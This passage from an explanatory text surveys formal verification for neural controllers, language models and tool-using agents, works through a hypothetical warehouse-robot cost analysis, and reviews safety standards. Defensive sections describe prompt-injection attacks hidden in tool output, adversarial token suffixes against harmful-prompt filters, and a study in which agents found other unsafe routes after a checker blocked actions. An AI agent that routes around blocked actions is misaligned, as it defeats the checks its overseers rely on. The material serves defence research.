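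To check whether the camera's margin still holds, the robot can compare the camera's estimates with later laser measurements of the same obstacles. If a 90% margin is well calibrated, the laser measurement should fall outside it for about 10 of 100 separate obstacles. There would be 20 or more such misses only about 0.2% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to slow down and recalibrate. The obstacles have to be separate because 100 consecutive images of one wall are likely to share the same error.

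## What can be certified for language models and agents

Once trained, a language model is also a fixed function that takes a list of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program builds the reply by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the list and running the model again. An agent is a language model whose replies can also call tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. In principle, a verifier could prove a rule about a language model as it does for a steering network, but nobody has yet proved a useful rule for a large language model over all prompts.

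### Why no verifier covers all prompts

The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every prompt in the worst case. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts. Other verifiers can bound whole ranges of inputs at once, as they do for the ACAS Xu networks, but with language models the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

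Attention layers, which move information between tokens, cause much of the looseness. For each token, an attention layer scores the other tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, both of which depend on the input, and then uses the scores as weights in an average. Such products have no simple Lipschitz constant. The slope of $x^2$, for example, is $2x$, which grows without limit. A real model's inputs are bounded, so some constant exists, but multiplying the constants of dozens of layers gives an enormous number. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, training the model to have a small constant would also damage it by preventing attention from focusing sharply on one token.

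Verifiers can tighten the bounds by using known properties of attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights, which lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the weights must add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights are exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token does get the most attention.

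With this and other improvements, the team tested 50 inputs on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They certified that the predicted next token stays ahead of the other 19 most likely candidates for 45 inputs, and ahead of the rest of the vocabulary for 20. One error term was estimated from samples and doubled for safety, so these results are not full proofs. The method also scales badly. Bounding the attention in one layer took about 22 seconds per input on this model and 2,700 seconds on a version with 355 million parameters.

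These certificates cover small changes to the numbers that represent each token. The largest change in these tests was about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified neighbourhood contains no other prompt of the same length. The certificates therefore don't cover what happens if the user replaces even a single word.

Even with better bounds, a verifier could not prove that a language model is harmless, because a specification needs a postcondition on the output and nobody has written one for "harmless". The dose at which a painkiller becomes dangerous is useful to a nurse, but the same text may harm someone in despair. Engineers could use a second network's harm score as the postcondition, but a proof would then show only that the model's outputs get acceptable scores from that network.

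*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends restricting proofs to sets of prompts with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern. This helps when the pattern matches too many texts to test each one. A form letter with one blank for a date doesn't need a proof, because a tester can run every version.

### Small filters for one kind of question

Researchers have proved properties of much smaller text classifiers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two filters of the kind used in the safeNLP benchmark. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other medical questions. A separate program, the embedding, turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The filters classified about 94% of test sentences correctly.

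The team drew regions around known sentences and tried to prove that the filter gives the same answer throughout each region. They also generated new rewordings of the sentences and counted how many fell inside a region.

| Regions | Filter | Regions proved | New rewordings inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small cubes | Machine question | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Very small cubes | Medical | 97.9% | 0.1% |
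| Cubes ten times wider | Machine question | 0% | 38.5% |
| Cubes ten times wider | Medical | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around rewordings | Machine question | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Boxes around rewordings | Medical | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The cubes that are easy to prove contain almost no new sentences, only 10 of 11,209 for the medical filter. Boxes that enclose a sentence and its rewordings offer a better compromise between ease of proof and coverage, and the verifier Marabou raised the proved shares in the last two rows to 11.7% and 61.6%. The last column counts all regions, proved or not. If the proved medical boxes contain a typical share of the rewordings, the proofs cover about 18% of the rewordings. Software made these rewordings with edits such as swapping letters and deleting words, so coverage of questions that people write may be lower.

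The proofs also depend on the embedding placing sentences with the same meaning close together. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model reword a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence falls inside a proved box, the filter is guaranteed to misclassify it.

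### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Another approach uses knowledge of how a model works to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the team could establish each model's exact accuracy by running them all.

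The weights implement a simple method. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can treat these two steps separately and use far fewer inputs, as long as it assumes the worst case for everything it leaves out.

| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
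| Check attention and copying separately | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but can't rule out errors on 30% of inputs, although the models get fewer than 0.1% wrong. This gap arises because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation doesn't account for, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that the method is useful mainly as a test of explanations, since a faithful explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

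Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, a second network that represents the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. The paper's main experiments use a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The resulting bound is informative for individual layers but not for the whole model, because each layer can magnify the error it receives, and eight layers that each doubled the error would multiply it by 256.

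Even a tight bound of this kind would apply only to average performance. A model that is right on 99.99% of prompts can still give dangerous answers to the remaining 0.01%.

### Proofs and programs that anyone can check

A language model doesn't need to be trusted if its output can be checked. In Dalal's experiment, Claude rewrote a cryptographic paper's theorems in Lean, and the proof checker would have rejected any faulty step, whoever wrote it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a model used this way as a tireless but fallible source of candidates. Its mistakes waste time and computing power, but the checker doesn't accept a wrong proof. The same applies to code accompanied by a proof that it meets a specification.

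The limit is how often the model succeeds. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models, including Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, wrote the annotations that a program verifier needs. The verifier accepted 855 of 2,727 functions, or 31.4%. The rate was 39.9% when the models received the most complete formal description of the intended behaviour and 24.6% when the description was in ordinary language. Models succeed less often on larger programs. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the success rate fell from over 58% for single functions to 3.69% for programs that combine several.

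These rates understate what current models can do, since *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports a breakthrough in formal proof with the frontier models of late 2025. Even a low rate limits only how many outputs get a certificate. The user may have to wait through many attempts, but checking a finished proof usually takes far less time than finding it.

Verification compares a program with its specification but offers little help in judging whether the specification captures the intent, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. The risk of a wrong specification is greater when a model writes both the specification and the program. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that in a system that checks a model's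 reasoning step by step in Lean, the model still supplies the statements to be proved.

### Testing a tool call before it runs

An agent's tool calls are easier to check than its prose because each call has a name and a few arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. A program can check each call and block it before it runs.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. With hand-written rules, the system blocked more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Each check added only milliseconds. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the household rules, 95.6% of the actions those rules flagged were risky, but they missed 29% of the risky actions. The misses matter more here because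 the system can't block an action that no rule covers.

Before deployment, *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a request such as "nurses may not see billing records" into a short program and a list of formal conditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the program, and then a verifier proves that the program meets the conditions. At run time, the program approves or rejects each action the agent proposes.

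VeriGuard was tested on agents under attack, such as by malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The table gives averages for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 61.7% of its tasks when it was not under attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| Another language model judges each action | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard stops the tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
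| VeriGuard explains the violation and asks for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| VeriGuard does both | 0% | 63.3% |

The proof added little measurable benefit on this benchmark. A language model acting as judge also stopped every attack, and in a separate test, VeriGuard already blocked every attack before formal verification was added. Most of the gain in completed tasks seems to come from telling the agent what it did wrong.

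The proof also doesn't cover the step in which a language model reads the conversation at run time and fills in the program's arguments, such as the user's role and the requested record. If the model enters "doctor" for a nurse, the proved program correctly applies the rule for doctors. On a benchmark of forbidden web actions, VeriGuard with GPT-4o missed 1% of the violations, and about 9% of the actions it blocked broke no rule. On a hospital database benchmark, it made no errors. Each check also requires a model call to fill in the arguments, so it takes much longer than AgentSpec's checks, which take milliseconds.

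Blocking individual actions doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle customers' transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has yet replicated this finding. VeriGuard's results are far better, but it was tested on different tasks and attacks.

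### Comparing an answer with a written policy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's policy document. Language models first translate the document into variables and rules, which an employee can review. At run time, the models translate each question and answer into the same variables. A logic solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on missing facts.

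Suppose a company grants parental leave to anyone it has employed for at least 12 months. If a user says they have worked there for eight months and the chatbot replies "you qualify", the answer contradicts the policy. If the user hasn't said how long they have worked there, the answer may be right, but it doesn't follow from the policy and what the user has said.

Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. A 2025 paper on this approach by Bayless and colleagues, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reports a soundness of more than 99%, which is a measured rate rather than soundness in the strict sense. The solver's logic is exact, but the translation can go wrong. Translating an answer several times and comparing the results catches some errors, but the extra model calls make the user wait longer. The system can check only statements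 that the policy's variables can express. For example, if the policy doesn't mention adoption, the solver can't determine whether an adoptive parent qualifies.

### A rule that holds while the money goes astray

Translation from ordinary language is the weak point of all these systems. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Even a translation that matches the wording can fail to capture what the writer intended.

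Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. To keep the money from going to some other Bob, they propose a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a family member:

$$\text{Transfer}(r, a) \land \lnot\,\text{Family}(r) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Confirmed}(r, a)$$

Here $r$ is the recipient and $a$ the amount. Now suppose that the user also has an uncle and a colleague called Bob.

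| Action the agent proposes | Result of the check | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Send $100 to Bob the son | Allowed | The right payment |
| Send $100 to Bob the colleague | User must confirm | A chance to stop the mistake |
| Send $100 to Bob the uncle | Allowed | A payment to the wrong person |
| Send $10,000 to Bob the son | Allowed | A payment 100 times too large |
| Buy a $100 gift card for a stranger | Not checked, because it isn't a transfer | A loss of $100 |

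The last three actions obey the rule, and a verifier could prove that they do. The engineer can add conditions for shared names, large amounts and purchases, but an agent could then make 100 small payments that each pass. Requiring confirmation for every action would close these gaps only if the user reads every request carefully. The rule needs to require that the payment match what the user meant, but the program has no variable for the user's intent.

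### Certificates for altered prompts

Some certificates cover changes to the wording of a prompt. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, a 2023 paper, Kumar and colleagues start from a filter that flags harmful prompts. An attacker might hide a harmful request from the filter by adding meaningless tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, works as follows for tokens added at the end:

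1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat this up to a chosen number of tokens, such as 20.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of these versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original is certain to catch the altered prompt too. If the filter misses the original, the certificate guarantees nothing. It also doesn't cover rewordings of the request.

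The number of checks the filter has to run depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If up to 20 tokens can be added only at the end, 21 checks are enough. If a block of up to 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter needs 1,811 checks, and if three tokens could be scattered anywhere, it needs 166,751. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the system would reject 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 84% after 1,811.

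Smoothing, which certifies images by adding noise, also works on text if the system hides words at random. Zeng and colleagues used this approach in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* in 2021. Suppose a filter sees only five randomly chosen words of a 50-word prompt, and the system takes a majority vote over many such samples. If an attacker replaces two words, a sample misses both with probability

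$$\frac{45 \times 44}{50 \times 49} = 80.8\%$$

The attack can therefore change at most 19.2% of the votes on average. If "harmful" would get more than 69.2% of the votes with unlimited samples, it keeps its majority whatever the two new words are. But a filter can't recognise many harmful requests from five words.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects the chatbot's reply instead of a filter's decision. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies. If the changes have an 80% chance of disabling the attack in each copy, the attack fails in a majority of 11 copies 98.8% of the time. But this calculation assumes that changing a few characters disables the attack, which was true of the odd strings of symbols that automated attacks produced at the time. The guarantee doesn't cover persuasive requests in plain English,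 which still work with a few typos.

### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

Engineers can also test a model on random prompts and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. If $n$ independent prompts produce no failure, the rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. For 3,000 prompts the limit is 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million prompts and a reliable way to recognise a failure. The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and attackers don't choose theirs at random.

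*Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) combines a statistical bound with a certificate for every call. It lets a deployed network use a learned update while limiting how far each prediction can move from the old network's. At the main setting, every class must keep at least 37% of the probability that the old network gave it. If a prediction fails this check, the system returns the old network's output, which happened in 7 of 2,048 test calls. The method took 1.42 times as long as running the old network alone.

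These tests used graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as papers that cite each other, and further tests used images and tables. None of the networks was a language model. The certificate also doesn't establish that a prediction is correct, or even that it stays the same. The predicted class's probability can fall from 90% to 33%, changing the prediction to another class, although a second limit restricts the average change across a call.

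Applying the method to a chatbot would require useful bounds on attention layers. The limit on how far each token's probability can fall would also have to be much stricter, because a reply consists of many predictions. If each of 100 tokens could fall to 37% of its old probability, the whole reply could become e<sup>100</sup> times less likely. Each token would have to keep 99% of its old probability for the whole reply to keep at least 37%.

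### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems aim for proofs about their systems' effects on the world. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

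Pek and Althoff's test car works this way on a small scale. Its world model predicts where other road users could go, its specification forbids collisions, and its verifier accepts a plan only if there is a safe escape. The proposal would extend this approach to much more general systems, with AI helping to write the models, specifications and proofs.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, objects that a proof concerns a model of the world, and that nobody can model people, biology or whole societies accurately enough for strong guarantees. Supporters can reply that a model needn't predict exactly what will happen if it overestimates the range of what could happen, as the car's does. This works on a road, where a pedestrian's top speed limits where they can be in two seconds. There is no comparable limit on how someone might respond to an email. If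 the model allowed for every reaction, the agent could never send an email, because none could be proved safe.

The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Finding proofs has since become much easier, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes, but specifications and world models still have to be written. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

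Guarantees are more realistic for agents with a narrow set of actions. In FEARL, a large model interprets the scene and a small module chooses the movement, so the analysis can concentrate on the module. A payment agent could be divided the same way, with a language model interpreting the request and a small verified program enforcing a daily spending limit. If the program keeps a running total and every payment has to pass through it, the limit holds even when the agent splits a large payment into many small ones. The limit would not prevent the agent from paying the wrong person.

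## Deciding which decision points need an online certificate

A small program that enforces a spending limit guards one decision point, the payment. Most systems have several, and a check at each of them would take computing time and send many good decisions to the fallback. Engineers can work out where a certificate is worthwhile in six steps:

1. List the decision points.
2. Write down the property that each one should satisfy.
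3. Find out which inputs an offline proof covers.
4. Measure how often the system operates outside that range.
5. For the remaining decisions, ask whether anyone could undo an error, how much time there is for a check, whether a fallback exists, and whether the certificate would catch the error they fear.
6. Compare the cost of the check with the losses it prevents. If a loss would be catastrophic, set a maximum failure rate instead.

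In this hypothetical example, a company runs 30 warehouse robots for 16 hours a day. Each robot drives between shelves, picks up boxes and takes them to a packing station. All figures for the robots, including prices, are invented.

### Listing the decision points and writing the properties

Decision points are easiest to find by working backwards from everything the system can change. This robot can turn its wheels, close its gripper and write to the stock database. The network that recognises boxes in its camera images sends its output only to the network that sets the grip force. A recognition error therefore does harm only when the gripper closes, so the two networks share a decision point.

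| Decision point | How often | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 36,000 times an hour | Don't drive forward with a shelf less than 30 cm ahead |
| Speed near people | 20 encounters an hour | Don't exceed 0.3 m/s within 1 metre of a person |
| Grip force | 200 times an hour | Hold the box without crushing it |
| Route | 20 times an hour | Take the quickest open route |
| Recording a box number | 200 times an hour | The number matches the label |

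Driving near a person uses the same wheels as ordinary steering, but it has its own row because a mistake there could injure someone. The last row is easy to decide if every box number ends in a check digit, calculated from the other digits so that any single misread digit can be detected. Testing it takes a few additions, so the robot can do it every time.

Turning a safety concern into a property usually takes several specialists. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe the workflow that recent standards recommend. A safety engineer starts with a requirement based on a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, and an expert in formal methods writes that limit in a form a verifier can use. They often need several rounds, partly because the three professions use different vocabularies. In the warehouse,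 "don't injure anyone" becomes a speed limit near people, and then

$$x_{\text{person}} < 1.0 \;\Longrightarrow\; v \le 0.3$$

for all values of the other inputs, where $x_{\text{person}}$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres and $v$ the commanded speed in metres per second.

The wording of a property also determines which tools can prove it. The speed limit concerns a single run of the network, but proving that "the robot can always stop before it reaches a person" requires a tool that also models the robot's motion.

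Some properties must be negated before a verifier can check them. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, one question was whether a cooling tower's controller could ever choose a fan speed in a certain range. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so the property to check is that no input leads to such a speed. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it is an input that makes the controller choose a speed in that range.

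Grip force depends on a camera image, so the team has to settle for local robustness, which means that small changes to the image must not change the chosen force.

### What the offline proof leaves over

Suppose the steering network is small enough for a verifier to prove the 30 cm rule over most of its input range. The team stores the certified regions and, as in selective shielding, plans to run a check only outside them. Before building the check, the team can record the robot's inputs during ordinary shifts and count how many fall outside the regions.

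This count is more useful than the certified volume. For the physical robot that Corsi, Kim and Fox tested, 22.9% of the input volume was uncertified, but the shield was active in only 7.8% of steps. They call the two figures consistent, though they need not be close.

Suppose the records show that the warehouse robot's inputs lie in the certified regions for 95% of its decisions. An 8-millisecond check then runs 1,800 times an hour and takes 14 seconds in total, compared with 288 seconds if it ran for every decision. The robot must also test whether each input lies in a certified region, which adds 3.6 seconds an hour at 0.1 milliseconds per test. The saving would disappear if each test took 7.6 milliseconds or more.

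The robot still needs a computer that can finish the check within one control period of 100 milliseconds, because any decision might fall outside the regions. Selective checking reduces the average load and may also prevent many unnecessary stops. A check that wrongly rejected 2% of the safe commands it examined would stop the robot about 720 times an hour if applied to every decision, but only about 36 times if applied to 1,800 of them.

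Leaving 34,200 decisions an hour unchecked is reasonable only if a verifier has proved the regions safe, since regions tested only by sampling may contain unsafe inputs.

The team should also look at where the other 5% occur. The robot might be outside the regions for 1% of its decisions in the aisles and 41% at the loading dock, where it spends a tenth of its time. In that case, another overnight run of the verifier on inputs typical of the dock could make most of the checks unnecessary.

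### Would a certificate help?

A robot can go back after a wrong turn, but it can't repair a crushed box. Many errors are reversible only for a while. An employee can easily correct a wrong stock database entry the same day, but not after the box has left for another city. The longer an error stays reversible, the stronger the case for finding it later, such as in a nightly audit, instead of checking each decision.

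The time available for certification depends on the decision. Steering allows less than 100 milliseconds. If a robot's arm takes two seconds to reach a box, the certifier can use those two seconds, provided the camera image is ready when the arm starts to move.

A certificate is also little use if the system has nothing safer to do when the check fails. The standards body ASTM made this a rule for aircraft in F3269, its standard on run-time assurance. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the version ASTM was then voting on. In that version, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition where an untrusted function will operate. If either is missing for a condition, they must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition. For the warehouse robot, braking is a good fallback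 on a level floor. If its brakes can't hold a full load on the ramp to the loading dock, the company must fit better brakes or keep loaded robots off the ramp.

Finally, the certificate has to catch the kind of error the team fears. If the network mistakes a box of glasses for a box of towels because the label faces away from the camera, it may do so by a wide margin, and a stability certificate would then certify the wrong answer. The certificate is more likely to catch errors in borderline cases, where a slightly different image would have led to a different force.

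The team can estimate how many errors a certificate catches by running the certifier on recorded mistakes. As a rough guide, the certifier written in Dafny abstained on 16.35% of clothing pictures in tests, and these included 62% of the network's errors. Abstaining on the same number of images at random would have caught about 16% of the errors.

The team should also try a simpler test, such as abstaining whenever the network's two highest scores are close. This test gives no guarantee, but if it catches as many of the recorded errors as the certificate does, with fewer abstentions, it is the better choice, at least where nobody is trying to deceive the network.

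### The cost rule

If losses are limited and the company can average them over many decisions, an online certificate is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c + a \cdot F$$

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per decision, where $p$ is the chance that the decision is wrong, $d$ is the share of errors the check catches, and $L$ is the loss from an error. The right side is the average cost of checking, where $c$ is the cost of one check, $a$ is the share of decisions on which the check abstains, and $F$ is the cost of using the fallback once.

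The error rate $p$ has to be the rate among the decisions that the check would examine. If the steering network breaks the 30 cm rule on one decision in a million, and all of these violations occur in the 5% of decisions outside the certified regions, the rate there is 20 in a million. A check that runs only there prevents 20 times as much loss per run as the overall rate suggests. Past error rates are a poor guide to $p$ if someone may attack the system.

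Now take grip force. The network gets the force badly wrong once in 10,000 grasps, and each error destroys goods worth $500 on average. The certificate catches half of the errors, so it prevents

$$0.0001 \times 0.5 \times \$500 = \$0.025$$

of damage per grasp. The check abstains on 30% of grasps, and a remote operator then sets the force. This takes the operator 8 seconds. At $30 an hour, each abstention costs $0.067, which averages $0.02 per grasp. Computing the certificate costs almost nothing. The company should therefore certify grip force, but only narrowly, since it gains half a cent per grasp.

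A small change in any of the figures would reverse the decision. Each row of the table changes one figure and keeps the others.

| Figure | Assumed | The check stops paying for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 12,500 |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | below 40% |
| Average loss | $500 | below $400 |
| Abstention rate | 30% | above 37.5% |
| Operator's time | 8 seconds | above 10 seconds |

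The company may not know the figures this precisely. If its error rate comes from 10 errors in 100,000 grasps, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 5,400, and the check might prevent between $0.012 and $0.046 in losses per grasp. To be reasonably sure that the check pays for itself, the company would need to see about 70 errors in 700,000 grasps. Its 30 robots make 700,000 grasps in about a week, but a company with one robot would need seven months.

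The rule also leaves out some costs. It assumes the operator never makes a mistake. An operator who also got one grasp in 10,000 badly wrong would cause damage of 0.3 × 0.0001 × $500 = $0.015 per grasp, three times what the company gains. The $0.067 also assumes the operator has other useful work between requests. An operator who serves five robots gets 300 requests an hour, which take 40 minutes. If the other 20 minutes are wasted, each request costs $0.10, and the check loses money.

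Development costs matter too, especially for small fleets. If the certifier costs $200,000 to develop and is used for three years, development adds $0.002 per grasp with 30 robots, but almost $0.06 with one.

The company can improve its margin by checking only the grasps where an error would be expensive. Suppose one box in ten holds goods worth $4,100 and the others hold goods worth $100, which gives the same average of $500. Each check costs $0.02 and prevents $0.205 of damage on an expensive box, but only $0.005 on any other. If the robot checks only the expensive boxes, which it can identify from the stock database, the average gain over all grasps rises from $0.005 to $0.0185, and the operator has 90% less work.

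Whether to certify route choices is easier to decide. The network picks a poor route on 2% of trips, and the delay costs $2. A check that caught half of these errors would save 0.02 × 0.5 × $2 = $0.02 per trip. But it would refer 20% of routes to a dispatcher, who needs a minute for each. At $30 an hour, that costs $0.50 per referral, or $0.10 per trip, so the company should not certify routes. The robot can also correct a poor route at the next junction.

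### When the loss is catastrophic

The cost rule fails for driving near people. Suppose we count a death as a $10 million loss. If the network kills one person per 10 million encounters, the expected loss is $1 per encounter, which justifies almost any check. If the rate is one per 10 billion, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent, which justifies hardly any. No test the company could afford would distinguish these two rates.

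Even with a known rate, the average would be the wrong measure. The rule treats one death as equal to 20,000 crushed boxes, so savings on boxes could offset a death, even though the company would keep the savings and the person killed would get nothing. Averaging also assumes that the company survives to make the next decision, but an accident might bankrupt it.

For losses like these, the company or a regulator first has to set a maximum failure rate. Cost can then help choose among the designs that meet it.

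A failure rate that sounds strict may still allow regular failures when encounters are frequent. The company's robots encounter people about 3.5 million times a year, so a limit of one failure in a million encounters allows three or four failures a year. To expect at most one failure in a century, the company would need a limit of one in 350 million.

Testing can't establish such a rate. As with random prompts for a language model, the company needs about 3 million independent, failure-free trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. If one failure occurs, it needs 4.7 million trials in total. The robots would take ten months to complete 3 million encounters, and the company would have to start again if it retrained the network. Showing that the rate is below one in 350 million would take more than a billion failure-free encounters, or 300 years.

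Corsi, Kim and Fox similarly say that the testing needed for 99.999% reliability ("five nines") is infeasible, and that failures may still occur under conditions the tests didn't include. Demonstrating this reliability at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free trials. A simulator could run that many, but their physical robot completed 18 runs with its shield.

Engineers need fewer trials if an accident requires two independent failures. About 3,000 failure-free trials show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the steering network and a separate emergency brake each pass such a test, multiplying the two limits puts the chance that both fail at once below one in a million, after only 6,000 trials in total. (The confidence falls to about 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.) But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent,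 and they may not be if the network and the brake use the same laser scanner, since a dirty lens can disable both.

A proof avoids most of this testing. In the warehouse, a few lines of code can cap the robot's speed near people regardless of the network's output, and engineers can prove that this code is correct. They must still show that the robot detects people reliably enough. They could do this with a safety-rated laser scanner that has a known failure rate and stops the robot for any object.

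### What the standards ask for

The document closest to the procedure above is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that engineers can't certify by traditional methods. It allows a person to serve as the recovery function. It also lets manufacturers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval, which suits networks that need retraining.

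As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the checking components need the same assurance level that the untrusted function would have needed. If the function's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the highest level. This makes $c$ in the cost rule much larger than an estimate based on computing time alone.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, sets out how to build and evaluate a safety argument for self-driving vehicles that operate without human supervision. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) calls this argument a safety case. It must show that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard also covers other products that operate without supervision, so it may be the most relevant of these documents for the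 warehouse robot.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) also relies on an argument written for each project. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. A carmaker therefore can't look up a permitted failure rate and has to justify its own. The document discusses the role of numerical targets, and its chapter on measures during operation includes regular re-evaluation of the argument and new approval after retraining. ISO has marked the document for revision, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a related technical report that experts began in June 2026.

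The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies this to the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs without such verification, it needs approval at a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

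EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

The aerospace industry's guideline on machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is late. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the guideline as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the guideline lacks for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many robot controllers, is due in mid-2027.

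| Document | Main demand | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | A monitor and a recovery function wherever an untrusted function operates | In force, 2021 edition |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for operation without supervision | In force, third edition (2023) |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for each project, and measures during operation | Published in 2024, due for revision |
| EASA specifications | Evidence in proportion to the risk, and monitoring in service | Proposed; responses to comments pending in September |
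| ARP6983 / ED-324 | A process for developing and assuring machine learning in aeronautical systems | Draft |

Other industries have even less guidance. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries such as chemical manufacturing, doesn't cover neural networks in safety systems.

### Signs of a wrong choice

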